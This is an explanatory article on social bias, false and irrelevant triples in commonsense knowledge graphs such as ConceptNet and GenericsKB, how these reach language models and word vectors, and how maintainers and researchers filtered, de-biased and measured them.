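# Biases and irrelevant concepts in commonsense knowledge graphs and their transfer into language models

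## Commonsense knowledge graphs and how they enter language models

A commonsense knowledge graph is a collection of everyday facts that a computer program can search. Each fact is a triple of the form (subject, relation, object), such as (knife, UsedFor, cutting) or (dog, HasA, tail). The subjects and objects are words or short phrases called concepts, and the relations come from a short fixed list. Most familiar concepts appear in many triples, so the triples form a network. A program can start from "dog" and follow the links to "tail" or "pet", and then to other concepts.

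ConceptNet is the graph that appears most often in this research. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2017) describes a version with over 21 million links among over 8 million concepts, 36 core relations, and at least 10,000 concepts in each of 83 languages. The many other graphs include ATOMIC 2020, whose 1.33 million facts cover social life and physical objects, and ASER, a much larger graph of events mined from text. NYU's catalogue *Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* lists both.

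Researchers wanted these collections because programs had trouble with inferences that people make without noticing. Singh (2002), in *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge*, gave the example of someone who types "My cat is sick" into a search engine. To turn that complaint into a useful search, a program needs to know that a cat is a kind of pet, that people care about their pets, and that a veterinarian helps sick animals. Singh gave a program those facts and a handful of rules for combining them, and it produced a search for "call a veterinarian".

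### Reporting bias

The easiest source of commonsense facts is existing text, but people seldom write down what everyone already knows, and what they do write leans towards the unusual. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme named this reporting bias, meaning the gap between how often something happens, or how typical it is, and how often people write about it.

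They measured the gap with word counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared about 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" outnumbered "was on time" by roughly fifteen to one. Where official statistics existed, they could compare the counts with how often events actually happened. In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed about once in every 122,000 miles and aeroplanes about once in every 80 million, yet plane crashes appeared in the text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

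Part of the explanation is the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which holds that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People rarely mention that a man has two legs, but they do mention that he has one, or that a pencil is blue, because the listener would otherwise assume the ordinary case. The other part is that people talk more about subjects that interest them, even rare ones.

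A program that treats repetition as evidence will therefore learn a distorted picture of the world. Knext, a system that extracts general claims from text, found the claim that a person may have eyes almost a million times, but the claim that a person may have a spleen fewer than 1,600 times. Counting more carefully does not fix this, at least not by itself. Gordon and Van Durme reported an earlier evaluation of 480 Knext claims in which judges preferred claims the system had found at least twice to those it had found once, but further repetitions did not affect the ratings.

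Their counts concern body parts, actions and accidents, not groups of people. The same thing plausibly happens with groups, though this is a guess. For example, a newspaper is more likely to report on a lawyer who steals from a client than on one who files papers on time.

### Where ConceptNet's facts come from

If text leaves out obvious facts, one alternative is to ask people for them. ConceptNet began as the graph version of Open Mind Common Sense, a website whose instructions asked volunteers for facts that "even a child could understand". By 2002, Singh had collected about 400,000 pieces of knowledge from about 8,000 users. Some wrote their own sentences, while others filled in blanks such as "A hammer is for ____" or "People want ____".

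Asking people directly solves the spleen problem, but a volunteer who wants to be helpful and believes something unflattering about a nationality or a trade may enter it as common sense. Fill-in-the-blank templates probably make this a little worse, since one like "People want ____" calls for a claim about everyone and has no slot for "some" or "in my experience". The collection also had many entries about people. Singh sorted about 5 percent of it under "properties of people", which would be around 19,000 entries.

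Verbosity, an online word game, supplied further facts. One player describes a secret word by completing templates, the other tries to guess it quickly, and the completed templates become candidate facts. A clue only has to lead the partner to the word, so a pun or a crude association can win the round even if the completed template is false. ConceptNet's maintainers mentioned when announcing version 5.8 that they already had rules for screening out bad answers from the game.

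Wiktionary, the volunteer-written dictionary, is by far the largest source. Its entries typically go wrong by losing context. A dictionary can state that a word is an offensive term for some group, explain its history and advise against using it. The program that turns definitions into triples keeps only the link between the slur and the ordinary word, so the slur appears as a plain synonym or associate. Archaic and obsolete meanings enter the graph the same way. The maintainers have since removed many of these entries.

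Experts built WordNet by grouping words by meaning and arranging the meanings in a hierarchy, so it is less likely to contain outright prejudice or nonsense. But importing its facts into ConceptNet can introduce errors. WordNet separates the senses of a word, whereas a ConceptNet concept is usually just the word as spelled, with all its senses together. Speer and colleagues gave the example of "lead", which is one concept in ConceptNet despite its several meanings. A fact that was precise in WordNet can therefore end up attached to the wrong meaning.

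DBpedia consists of facts from the data boxes on Wikipedia pages, and ConceptNet includes some of them. The selection of facts can be skewed even if each one is accurate. *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (Kraft and Usbeck, 2022), a survey of social bias in knowledge graphs, cites research that compared DBpedia's coverage of places with where people live and found that DBpedia mostly represents the western, industrialised world.

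Writers often describe ConceptNet as "crowdsourced", and the NYU catalogue lists it as primarily so. Whether that is right depends on whether Wiktionary counts. ConceptNet's maintainers, in the project's wiki, count it because volunteers write it, but those volunteers were compiling a dictionary and had not been asked for common sense. Wiktionary accounts for 18.1 million of the 21 million links in version 5.5, or about 86 percent. The remaining 3 million or so include the answers from volunteers who were asked for common sense and the data from word games, along with WordNet, DBpedia, a Japanese dictionary and part of an older hand-built system called Cyc. The answers and games matter more than their share suggests, since they supply much of the variety of relations, such as UsedFor and PartOf. Still, an offensive triple in ConceptNet does not necessarily reflect a volunteer's opinion, because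 it may come from a dictionary entry that lost its usage label.

### False, stereotyping and irrelevant triples

A false triple is an untrue claim about the world, such as the claim that pigs may fly, which Knext extracted from the idiom "when pigs fly". In ConceptNet's notation, this would be (pig, CapableOf, fly). ConceptNet's maintainers write in their FAQ that isolated falsehoods will probably always remain, and that machine learning can handle errors as long as they are not systematic.

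A stereotyping triple attaches a quality to a whole group of people. In *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) audited ConceptNet and another collection called GenericsKB. They found (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest) and (church, UsedFor, brain washing) in ConceptNet. They also count flattering generalisations, such as "British people are brilliant", as stereotypes.

Fact-checking does not solve the problem with triples like these. Some lawyers are dishonest, and RelatedTo means only that two words are related in some way, so the lawyer triple is hard to refute literally. The objection is that it suggests dishonesty is part of being a lawyer. Kraft and Usbeck make a similar point with a case in which every fact is correct. A graph that contains only male US presidents is accurate, but a program that infers from it who can become president will draw the wrong conclusion.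 The maintainers' reassurance about isolated mistakes also doesn't fit stereotypes well, because if the entries about one group are mostly biased in the same direction, adding more of them does not cancel the error.

An irrelevant triple may be true and inoffensive but useless for the task. Gordon and Van Durme remark that a program told "John is a person" should conclude that he probably has a job, not that he has skin cells, although he does have them. Ambiguous words produce more obvious cases. If a system processing a sentence about walking a dog on a lead retrieves (lead, IsA, metal), "metal" is an irrelevant concept, meaning a concept from the graph with no bearing on the sentence or question at hand. The same triple would help with a question about old roofs, so developers can't delete irrelevant triples in advance. A triple can also have more than one defect. For example, (lawyer,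 RelatedTo, dishonest) is both irrelevant and stereotyping when the question is where lawyers eat lunch.

Stereotyping triples threaten to cause what is usually called representational harm. Mehrabi and colleagues adopt a definition on which this harm occurs "when systems reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity", whether by stereotyping a group, denigrating it, failing to recognise it or under-representing it. Allocational harm, by contrast, is the unfair distribution of opportunities and resources, such as loans. Lawyers are not obviously a subordinated group, and the definition arguably fits religious or ethnic stereotypes better. The audit nevertheless covered professions as well as origin, gender and religion, and the lawyer triple is mild enough to trace into language models without distressing readers.

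### Four routes into a model

Knowledge injection is any method of giving a language model the content of a graph, during training or when the model answers. Four methods are relevant here, and any of them can pass the triple (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest) to a model. With all four, it is difficult to trace the association to the graph, because the model may have linked lawyers with dishonesty before it received anything from ConceptNet.

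A pre-trained language model has learned from a large body of text before anyone adapts it to a task, and that text can contain biased claims that did not come from a graph. GenericsKB, which consists of sentences from public websites, includes the claim that lawyers are a "registered menace to society". A model can also recognise much of what is in ConceptNet without having trained on it. *Commonsense Knowledge Mining from Pretrained Models* (Feldman, Davison and Rush, 2019) tested the language model BERT, with no training on the graph, on 2,400 triples, half of them genuine Open Mind Common Sense entries and half spoiled by swapping in a random element. BERT scored 78.8 on F1, a measure that combines how many genuine triples a system finds with how many of its picks are genuine. That is better than the 66.7 from calling every triple genuine, but below the 89.2 of the best system trained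 on ConceptNet. A model's output can therefore resemble the graph without having come from it.

So a biased output from a model with a graph is not yet evidence of transfer. If $b$ is some measure of bias, the quantity of interest is

$$b(\text{model with graph}) - b(\text{same model without graph}).$$

A positive difference doesn't show which part of the graph made the model more biased, or whether the extra training would have done so regardless of content. To find out, researchers need to train the same model on a copy of the graph without the suspect triples and compare the results. The difference can also be zero or negative. A graph full of stereotypes might still be less biased than the text the model learned from, so adding it could reduce the model's bias.

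#### Merging the graph into word vectors

The oldest of the four routes runs through word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word's meaning, so that similar words have similar lists, and many language systems take such vectors as their input. Programs usually learn them from which words occur near each other in text. Speer and colleagues then adjusted the vectors with ConceptNet, using a technique called retrofitting. Write $\hat q_i$ for the original vector of word $i$, and $q_i$ for its new one. Retrofitting looks for the new vectors that make this sum as small as possible:

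$$\Psi(Q) = \sum_{i} \Big[ \alpha_i \lVert q_i - \hat q_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{(i,j)\in E} \beta_{ij} \lVert q_i - q_j \rVert^2 \Big]$$

The first term penalises moving a word away from its position learned from text. The second penalises distance between any two words that the graph links, where $E$ is the set of links. The weights $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_{ij}$ set the strength of each penalty. For ConceptNet, the $\beta$ values come from the weights on its links. ConceptNet's maintainers describe these weights as "made-up numbers" in the code that reads each source.

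The lawyer triple adds to the sum a penalty on the distance between "lawyer" and "dishonest", which pulls the two words together. If one holds the neighbours fixed and counts each link once, the best new position for a word is a weighted average of its old position and its neighbours' positions. In an invented example where the old position and each of fifty links have a weight of 1, "dishonest" contributes only one fifty-first of the new vector for "lawyer". A dozen links to "liar", "crook" and similar words would have a much larger effect.

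Evidence of transfer would be that "lawyer" is closer to "dishonest" after retrofitting than before, and that the extra closeness disappears when someone rebuilds the vectors without the graph's link between the two words. The comparison with the starting vectors, which don't use the graph, is needed because Speer and colleagues started from vectors pretrained on 100 billion words of Google News and 840 billion words of web pages, and that training may already have brought the two words together.

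#### Turning triples into training sentences

Language models learn from text, so another method is to rewrite each triple as a sentence and train the model on the sentences. The rewriting usually relies on templates. Feldman and colleagues turned (ferret, AtLocation, pet store) into "You are likely to find a ferret in a pet store", but they also mistakenly turned (golf, HasProperty, good) into "golf is a good". In a sample of 100 sentences from their ConceptNet test, nine misrepresented the triple. Rewriting can therefore introduce errors that were not in the graph.

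The 2021 audit renders the lawyer triple as "lawyer is related to dishonest". Training on such sentences adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that the model gives them a higher probability. After training, the triple is no longer a separate entry that anyone can look up or remove. COMET, which generates new commonsense facts, and a story generator by Guan and colleagues were both built by further training a pre-trained model on material from ConceptNet.

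To detect transfer, a researcher could give the model an opening such as "The lawyer was known for being" and compare the probability of "dishonest" before and after the training. Ideally, the researcher would also train another copy of the model for just as long on harmless triples, since training on any short, blunt generalisations might make a model more likely to generalise about everyone.

#### Passing a subgraph to a graph encoder

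Question-answering systems often keep the graph outside the language model. For each question, the system identifies the concepts in the question and candidate answers, then retrieves a subgraph, the small part of the graph that connects them. A second neural network, the graph encoder, converts the subgraph into numbers. The system combines these with the language model's representation of the question to score each answer. KagNet, by Lin and colleagues, is an early system that applied a graph network to ConceptNet in this way.

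Here the lawyer triple can have an effect only when the system retrieves it, most likely because a question mentions a lawyer and one of the answers mentions dishonesty. The encoder may also have learned to give RelatedTo links little weight if they seldom pointed to correct answers in the training questions.

This arrangement makes it easy for a researcher to delete the link from the subgraph, ask the same question again and see whether the score for the "dishonest" answer falls. If it falls, the link was contributing. If the score does not fall, the stereotype may still have come from neighbouring links, or it may have been in the language model from the start. To tell which, the researcher needs a version of the system trained on the same questions without a graph encoder. Deleting the whole subgraph from a finished system is a weaker substitute, because that system was trained with subgraphs.

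#### Putting triples into the prompt

For a model that accepts written instructions, the simplest method is to retrieve triples, write them as text and paste them into the prompt above the question. The model's weights do not change, and the triples affect only that conversation.

Pasting a triple into the prompt is also the easiest route to test, since the no-graph comparison is the same prompt without the triple. If the triple is about lawyers, it seems worth running a control prompt with a neutral line about lawyers, because any mention of them might shift the answer. It also seems worth asking a question that the model cannot answer by repeating the triple. For example, the question could describe a lawyer and a baker, give no clue as to which of them took some missing money, and make the model choose. If the model picks the lawyer in 50 runs out of 100 without the triple and in 70 with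 it, and the neutral line changes nothing, then the triple has had an effect. If it picks the lawyer 70 times either way, the model is biased against lawyers and the triple has not added to that bias.

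## How ConceptNet's maintainers removed slurs from the graph and stereotypes from its word vectors

ConceptNet's maintainers deleted offensive links from the graph. They also altered ConceptNet Numberbatch, the word vectors they compute from the graph and large collections of text, to remove stereotypes. The most thorough cleaning of the graph came more than nine months after the latest release of the vectors, so the vectors don't reflect it.

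### How a slur ends up next to an ordinary word

When ConceptNet imports a Wiktionary definition without its warning, only a link between a slur and an ordinary word remains. In May 2020, when she announced ConceptNet 5.8, Robyn Speer, who led the development of ConceptNet 5, described how this affects searches.

The link between a slur and an ordinary word works in both directions. Dictionary readers mostly find a slur by looking it up, but ConceptNet shows every link that touches a concept, so a person who looks up an ordinary word, such as the name of a nationality, also sees any slurs linked to it. Speer wrote that looking up an ordinary word could produce "a list of hateful synonyms". A question-answering system that retrieves the concepts linked to a nationality could also retrieve slurs for it, even if nothing in the question was offensive.

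### The filters in versions 5.5.5 and 5.8

The maintainers had been removing bad material for years by then. According to ConceptNet's *Changelog* (2019), in 2013 they dropped ReVerb, a source that extracts facts from web text, because they "couldn't filter it well enough". In November 2016 they removed some vandalism from Open Mind Common Sense. Version 5.5.5, from July 2017, filtered out more of its entries, which the ConceptNet release notes describe as harmful assertions from "disruptive or confused" contributors.

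The maintainers had filtered out some of those assertions before, but they came back because a change in how ConceptNet represents terms had "defeated the filters". The release notes do not explain further, but Speer and colleagues describe a change that could have had this effect. Up to version 5.4, ConceptNet reduced English words to a root form, so "drive" and "driving" were one concept and "United States" became "unite state". Version 5.5 kept the words as people write them. A filter that looks for the old form of a term would miss the new one.

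These filters mostly worked by source. The maintainers could drop a contributor or topic area that had produced a lot of bad data, and they used similar rules of thumb for bad answers from the Verbosity game. They needed a finer filter for Wiktionary, because it supplies most of the graph and most of its entries are unobjectionable. In version 5.8, the program that reads Wiktionary looks for labels that editors put on individual definitions, such as "offensive" or "slur", and passes them on so that the build process can leave those definitions out. The same mechanism removes definitions labelled archaic or obsolete without affecting a word's other meanings. Since the editors don't label everything consistently, Speer also extended the blocklist, a file of links that the maintainers exclude by hand.

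This does little to remove stereotypes. Wiktionary's editors have no reason to label either "lawyer" or "dishonest" as offensive, so a link between them would stay in the graph unless someone had added it to the blocklist.

Speer looked through "a lot of unfortunate words" to check the results, but she acknowledged that she had not looked at everything and could only really check in English. ConceptNet also has substantial vocabularies in dozens of other languages. Because Wiktionary had changed its formatting, the maintainers had to keep an older copy of its English edition, although they could update their French and German copies to 2020. Any warning label that English editors had added after the older copy was made would have had no effect.

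She also reported that the filtering caused no significant change in ConceptNet's semantic benchmarks. The benchmarks that Speer and colleagues had used in 2017 mostly test whether a program ranks pairs of words by relatedness in the same order as people do. If the 2020 benchmarks were similar, the result is good evidence that the filter did no damage, but it doesn't show that the filter caught most of the slurs, because missing them would hardly change scores on a test of ordinary vocabulary. Speer did not report how many links the filter removed, or how many offensive ones remained in a sample.

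### Whether anyone still maintains ConceptNet

As of December 2026, ConceptNet 5.8 appears to be the last release. In April 2021, on her last day at Luminoso, the company that ran the project, Speer (2021) announced that she could no longer update its blog. She wrote that "ConceptNet will continue" and gave a new address for future posts. The front page of the project's wiki dates from May 2021. The graph is still useful to researchers, but it doesn't seem to have an active maintainer to act on the emails about offensive links that Speer had invited.

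Many users probably never received the 2020 filter. In June 2021, Basaldúa (2021) pointed out in *An updated prebuilt graph of version 5.8* that the website was running version 5.8 while the newest prebuilt download was 5.7. He asked the project's mailing list where to find the newer one, and the thread shows no reply. ConceptNet (2020) published the raw data for version 5.8, so users could build the graph themselves, but downloading an existing file is much easier. The build for version 5.5.5 already needed 30 GB of memory at its peak. PyKEEN, a software library for training models on graphs, fetches version 5.7.0, and the 2021 audit that found the lawyer triple also used version 5.7.

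Whatever the 2020 filter removed from the graph could also still be influencing the word vectors. The current recommended download on ConceptNet's Numberbatch page is version 19.08, from August 2019, which the maintainers built on ConceptNet 5.7.

### How a link moves a word vector

Numberbatch relies on retrofitting, which pulls the vectors of linked words together. Faruqui and colleagues proposed the method in *Retrofitting Word Vectors to Semantic Lexicons* (2014) as a step after training, so it works on vectors from any source.

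Two words are enough to show how strong the pull can be. Suppose that a word vector is a single number instead of a list of 300, and that training on text has put "lawyer" at 0 and "dishonest" at 1. The graph has one link between them. If $a$ and $b$ are the new positions of "lawyer" and "dishonest", the sum that retrofitting minimises becomes:

$$\alpha_1 (a - 0)^2 + \alpha_2 (b - 1)^2 + \beta (a - b)^2$$

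With all three weights set to 1, the sum is 1 if the words stay where they are and 0.5 if both move to the midpoint. The sum is smallest, at 1/3, when $a = 1/3$ and $b = 2/3$, which reduces the distance between the words from 1 to 1/3. Strengthening the link by raising $\beta$ to 2, with the other weights still at 1, reduces the distance to 1/5.

The formula doesn't account for the type of relation a link represents, so two links with the same weight have equal influence, even if one came from a definition of a neutral synonym and the other from a definition that warned readers not to use the word.

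Speer and colleagues use a version called expanded retrofitting, which also gives vectors to words that appear in the graph but not in the text-based vectors. Such a word has no old position to stay near, so its $\alpha$ is zero. If a rare slur of this kind links only to the ordinary name of a group, it lands on top of that name, and the name itself does not move. If the slur also links to a general insult, it pulls the name and the insult toward each other. Suppose the name starts at 0 and the insult at 1, again with weights of 1. Retrofitting moves the name to 1/4 and the insult to 3/4, with the slur halfway between them, although the graph has no direct link between the two. In the real graph every word has many other links, so the effect of any one is smaller, but the example shows how deleting a slur could change the vector of an inoffensive word.

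To make Numberbatch, Speer and colleagues retrofitted two sets of word vectors, word2vec from Google News and GloVe from web pages. Retrofitting tends to pull vectors towards those of heavily connected concepts such as "person", so they subtracted the average from the retrofitted vectors to keep words distinguishable. They then combined the two sets into one with 300 numbers per word. Later releases added vectors learned from film and television subtitles.

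### The 2017 de-biasing step

The stereotypes that worried Speer had come largely from the text. When she tried to use word vectors to measure how positive or negative restaurant reviews were, Mexican restaurants kept scoring lower than their reviews justified. In *ConceptNet Numberbatch 17.04* (2017), she explained that web pages often use "Mexican" near "illegal", so the system had learned that the two words mean similar things. Another source was pornography, which makes up a lot of the web and teaches a system degrading associations for words like "girlfriend" and "Asian". Neither example involves a link in ConceptNet.

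Version 17.04 of Numberbatch, from April 2017, was the first with a step to reduce such associations. It adapts a method that Bolukbasi and colleagues published in 2016 for gender. First, a classifier sorts words by whether a gender distinction is appropriate for them. "Homemaker" and "programmer" should not differ in gender, but "mother" and "father" should, because a system that lost that difference could no longer interpret "she" or "uncle". Speer used judgments that Bolukbasi and colleagues had collected from crowd workers about which distinctions people consider appropriate.

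The next step changes only the words for which the distinction is inappropriate. The idea is that gender corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of vectors, which researchers can estimate from the differences between pairs like "he" and "she". If $u$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the new vector for a word is

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u)\,u$$

The product $v \cdot u$ measures how far the word's vector points in the gender direction, and the formula subtracts that amount, an operation called projection. Afterwards "programmer" leans towards neither "he" nor "she", at least along $u$. Speer then tested the result on words she had not used to find the bias, and reported that the gender bias had fallen to almost nothing.

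Ethnicity and religion were harder, because nobody had collected similar judgments about which distinctions to keep. Speer removed the correlation between words for ethnic and religious groups and words with positive or negative sentiment. After this step, "Mexican" should be less likely to appear near unpleasant words. This aim is narrower than removing stereotypes, since many stereotypes are neither clearly positive nor clearly negative. An association between a nationality and driving taxis, for example, might well survive.

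### The name test

Speer described her main test in *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, a July 2017 ConceptNet tutorial. She built a simple sentiment classifier from standard parts and trained it on a published list of positive and negative words, using only their vectors. She held back a tenth of the list for testing, and with GloVe vectors the classifier labeled 95.0 percent of those words correctly. The classifier can also score any other word, and averaging the word scores gives a score for a sentence.

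It gave sentences with no opinion in them different scores depending on the cuisine or name they mentioned. "Let's go get Italian food" scored 2.04, while the same sentence with "Mexican" scored 0.39. "My name is Emily" scored 2.23 and "My name is Shaniqua" scored −0.47.

To measure the problem, she used lists of first names in four groups: 50 typical of white Americans, 50 typical of black Americans, 30 Hispanic, and 30 Arab or Muslim. GloVe had vectors for 153 of the 160. She computed an F-value, which compares the variation in scores between the groups with the variation within them. A higher F-value means that a name's group makes more difference to its score. She repeated the procedure with word2vec and Numberbatch 17.04.

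| Word vectors | F-value | Probability of an F-value this high if the groups did not differ | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 13.0 | 0.00000013 | 95.0% |
| word2vec | 15.6 | 0.0000000074 | 94.3% |
| Numberbatch 17.04 | 3.8 | 0.012 | 97.5% |

For GloVe, group membership accounted for about 21 percent of the variation in the names' scores. For Numberbatch, the F-value implies roughly 7 percent, assuming about the same number of names had vectors. That is a large improvement, but the difference between the groups is still bigger than chance would easily explain. Speer answered "No" to her own question about whether people could stop worrying about algorithmic racism.

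We cannot tell from the test whether the graph made the vectors more or less biased. GloVe and word2vec use no graph, so their high F-values show how much bias text alone can produce. Numberbatch differs from them in several ways, because its makers merged vectors from different texts, retrofitted them to ConceptNet and then de-biased the result. The graph may have diluted the bias from the text, or it may have added some bias and the de-biasing step removed more than the graph had added.

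An easy way to estimate roughly how much de-biasing contributed would be to run the name test on Numberbatch 17.02, which came out before the de-biasing step existed and is still on the project's list of downloads. If it scored around 13, most of the improvement would probably have come from de-biasing, whereas a score around 4 would mean it had come from the graph or the merging. The two releases may differ in other ways, so a cleaner experiment would build one set of vectors and save it before and after de-biasing.

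### Sweeney and Najafian's measure

Numberbatch also did better in an evaluation from outside the project. In *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, Sweeney and Najafian (2019) trained the same sort of classifier on the same list of positive and negative words. They gave it neutral words for nationalities and religions instead of names, and recorded the predicted probability that each word was negative.

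They call their measure relative negative sentiment bias. For each group it takes the probability $f_i$ that the group's word is negative, and converts it into a share $p_i$ of the total for all $t$ groups. It then measures how far the shares are from equal:

$$p_i = \frac{f_i}{\sum_j f_j}, \qquad \text{RNSB} = \sum_{i=1}^{t} p_i \log (t\,p_i)$$

For two groups with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, the shares are 0.25 and 0.75 and the measure is about 0.13. It would be zero if both probabilities were 0.4 or both were 0.9, so it detects unequal treatment of groups but not equal hostility toward all of them.

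For nationalities, the bias scores were 0.6225 for GloVe, 0.1945 for word2vec and 0.0102 for ConceptNet's vectors. For religions, they were 0.3692, 0.1026 and 0.0291. Sweeney and Najafian describe the bias in ConceptNet's vectors as an order of magnitude lower than in the others. This understates the difference for nationalities, where GloVe's score is 61 times as high as ConceptNet's, and slightly overstates it for religions, where word2vec's is only about three and a half times as high.

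The two evaluations differ on which of the older sets is more biased. Speer's F-value is slightly higher for word2vec, while Sweeney and Najafian's measure is more than three times as high for GloVe. The results evidently depend on which words represent each group and how the differences are added up. Numberbatch is the least biased by a wide margin in both evaluations, so that finding seems fairly solid.

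The cause of the lower bias is less clear. Sweeney and Najafian attribute it to the mixture of curated sources behind ConceptNet's vectors and do not discuss the de-biasing step, even though they cite Speer's announcement of it. Their comparison cannot support that explanation any better than Speer's could. Merely mixing GloVe with word2vec seems unlikely to give a score for nationalities 19 times lower than the better of the two. Both evaluations also measure the sentiment attached to groups, which Speer's procedure for ethnicity and religion was designed to reduce. They are fair tests of whether it worked, but they are of little use for detecting stereotypes that have no obvious sentiment.

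### Bias that projection leaves behind

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that projection mostly hides gender bias. If the gender direction were one of the 300 numbers in each vector, projection would set that number to zero for "nurse", "receptionist" and "caregiver" but leave the other 299 unchanged. "Nurse" would no longer be close to "she", but it would still be close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and other words that people associate with women, and a program could work out the association from those.

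They tested this on the vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues had de-biased. They took the 500 words with the strongest male bias and the 500 with the strongest female bias before de-biasing, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. A program then divided the 1,000 words into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original male and female lists with 92.5 percent accuracy, compared with 99.9 percent before de-biasing and about 50 percent expected by chance.

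In another experiment they trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict whether a word had originally leaned male or female, and tested it on 4,000 others. It was right 88.9 percent of the time on the de-biased vectors and 98.3 percent on the originals. A second method, which tries during training to confine gender to one number that users can discard, hid gender better in the clustering test but worse in this one, where the classifier was right 96.5 percent of the time.

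Some of what the classifier recovers may be harmless. Nurses and caregivers do similar work, so vectors that placed the two words far apart would be worse. But Gonen and Goldberg are concerned about what a later system could do with the pattern. A program that sorts job applications might learn from past decisions to prefer some words that men tend to use, then extend that preference to similar words, without ever encountering "he" or "she".

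They did not test Numberbatch. Their objection very probably applies to its treatment of gender, which adapts one of the two methods they examined. It is less certain to apply to ethnicity, because Speer's procedure targets sentiment and there is no equivalent experiment. Still, "Mexican" probably keeps most of its old neighbours, and some of those could reintroduce the negative associations indirectly. Speer's own test still shows a difference between groups of names, which is consistent with this. When Speer released Numberbatch 19.08, she wrote on the ConceptNet blog that readers who thought de-biasing was insufficient were "very right", but that it was still worth doing. She also advised readers to test the outputs of the systems they build.

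More recent work supports Gonen and Goldberg on gender. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) measured how the differences between pairs such as "he" and "she" spread over several directions in GloVe, word2vec and a third set of vectors, fastText. The main direction accounted for about 48 percent of the variation and the first ten for over 93 percent. Removing the main direction alone brought the direct bias of neutral words, meaning how far they point towards male or female, almost to zero. They also measured associative bias, which compares how close sets of words, such as those for different professions, are to male and to female words. It fell more slowly and less regularly as they removed further directions, and sometimes rose again.

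### Whether de-biasing costs accuracy

In Speer's tutorial, Numberbatch was less biased than GloVe and word2vec and also classified sentiment more accurately (97.5 percent, against 95.0 and 94.3). She argued that users did not have to choose between fairness and quality, because the racism in the older vectors had never been accurate.

This was sound advice for someone choosing between the three sets of word vectors, but it doesn't show that de-biasing has no effect on accuracy. Numberbatch also draws on a large graph that the other two lack, and the graph could have raised accuracy by more than de-biasing lowered it. In 2016, before there was any de-biasing step, Speer and colleagues had found that Numberbatch outperformed word2vec and GloVe on word relatedness, so the graph or the merging probably explains much of the gain in sentiment accuracy too.

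Speer had already reported in her April announcement that the step lowered the overall result on the word-relatedness tests by about 1 percent. That is much smaller than the margin of error, so the real loss could be zero. She wrote that Numberbatch could give up 1 percent "for a good cause". I think this admission of a small trade-off is a better summary than the heading in the tutorial.

Other researchers have found that de-biasing does more damage to word vectors. Kresin and colleagues report that each additional direction they removed moved the vectors further and tended to change which words were nearest neighbours, and they conclude that reducing bias conflicts with preserving meaning. However, they did not test the vectors on a task like sentiment classification, and movement is not a loss in itself, since de-biasing is meant to move the vectors somewhat. According to *OSCaR* (2020),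 projection can also weaken the association between "pregnant" and words like "female" and "mother", which a program may need to work out who "she" refers to in a sentence. Speer's sorting step is meant to protect such words, so the damage depends partly on how well the classifier sorts them.

ConceptNet's maintainers did not always use de-biased vectors themselves. For a 2018 competition on telling apart the meanings of words, they used a set with "biased" in its file name to show that it had not been de-biased. In a tutorial about their competition system, they explained that they "didn't want to complicate things" and warned that the system would probably behave badly if asked about people's names, gender or ethnicity.

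## The 2021 audit of ConceptNet and GenericsKB

Mehrabi and colleagues examined the statements in ConceptNet and GenericsKB directly, whereas Speer's name test and Sweeney and Najafian's measure examined word vectors, which mix the graph with ordinary text. They collected statements about 329 targets, or words for groups of people, and ran two classifiers to find the positive and negative ones. The classifiers labeled about 4 percent of the ConceptNet statements and more than a third of those from GenericsKB as positive or negative. These figures are hard to interpret because the classifiers often disagree with human readers and a negative statement that mentions a group need not be a stereotype about it.

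### How GenericsKB's makers chose its sentences

GenericsKB is a collection of sentences, so it is a graph only in a loose sense. Bhakthavatsalam, Anastasiades and Clark (2020) built it to collect generics, which are general statements about a category, such as "Tigers are striped". They started with 1.7 billion sentences, nearly all of them from 280 gigabytes of text that a web crawler had collected from .edu sites in 2001. The rest came from Simple English Wikipedia and a corpus of science and general sentences. After removing computer code, foreign-language text and other unusable text, they used 27 handwritten rules to pick out 3.4 million likely generics. About nine in ten of these came from the 2001 crawl, so GenericsKB largely reflects what university websites, most of them American, contained that year.

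The rules favour unhedged statements. A sentence that starts with a plain plural ("Dogs are...") is a good candidate, but the rules exclude any sentence with a negation, a personal pronoun or a verb like "would". They could therefore admit "Lawyers are dishonest" but not "Lawyers are not dishonest".

Next, crowd workers judged whether 10,000 of the candidates expressed a useful, general truth, and a classifier trained on their answers scored all 3.4 million. The audit used a version called GenericsKB-Best, which contains the 774,621 sentences that scored above a threshold, plus 246,247 short ones that a program generated from ConceptNet, WordNet and a third collection. The audit therefore probably compared ConceptNet with some sentences derived from it.

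Two people checked 100 of GenericsKB's natural sentences and accepted 85 percent as useful general truths. Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues also list some sentences that were wrongly included, such as a joke that defines democracy as four wolves and a lamb voting on lunch. The sentence that calls lawyers a "registered menace to society" may well be a similar joke. A researcher could check this using the text around each natural sentence, which GenericsKB stores, but the audit classified each sentence on its own.

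### The targets and the two classifiers

Mehrabi and colleagues took 321 of their targets from StereoSet, a dataset that tests language models for stereotypes, and added a few they thought were missing, such as "Armenian". The list has 120 professions, nearly 160 words for places and peoples, 40 gendered words and about a dozen words about religion. Some don't fit the idea of a social group. "Prisoner" is listed as a profession. The list includes "Iraq" as well as "Iraqi", so a fact about the country's rivers would count as a statement about a target. The gendered words include pronouns such as "she" and "him", which GenericsKB's rules exclude.

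The researchers collected every triple in ConceptNet 5.7, the version before the 5.8 clean-up, that had a target as its subject or object. They used templates to turn these triples, more than 100,000 in all, into sentences. For example, (American, IsA, citizen_of_America) became "American is a citizen of America". They also took the roughly 30,000 sentences in GenericsKB-Best whose recorded topic was a target.

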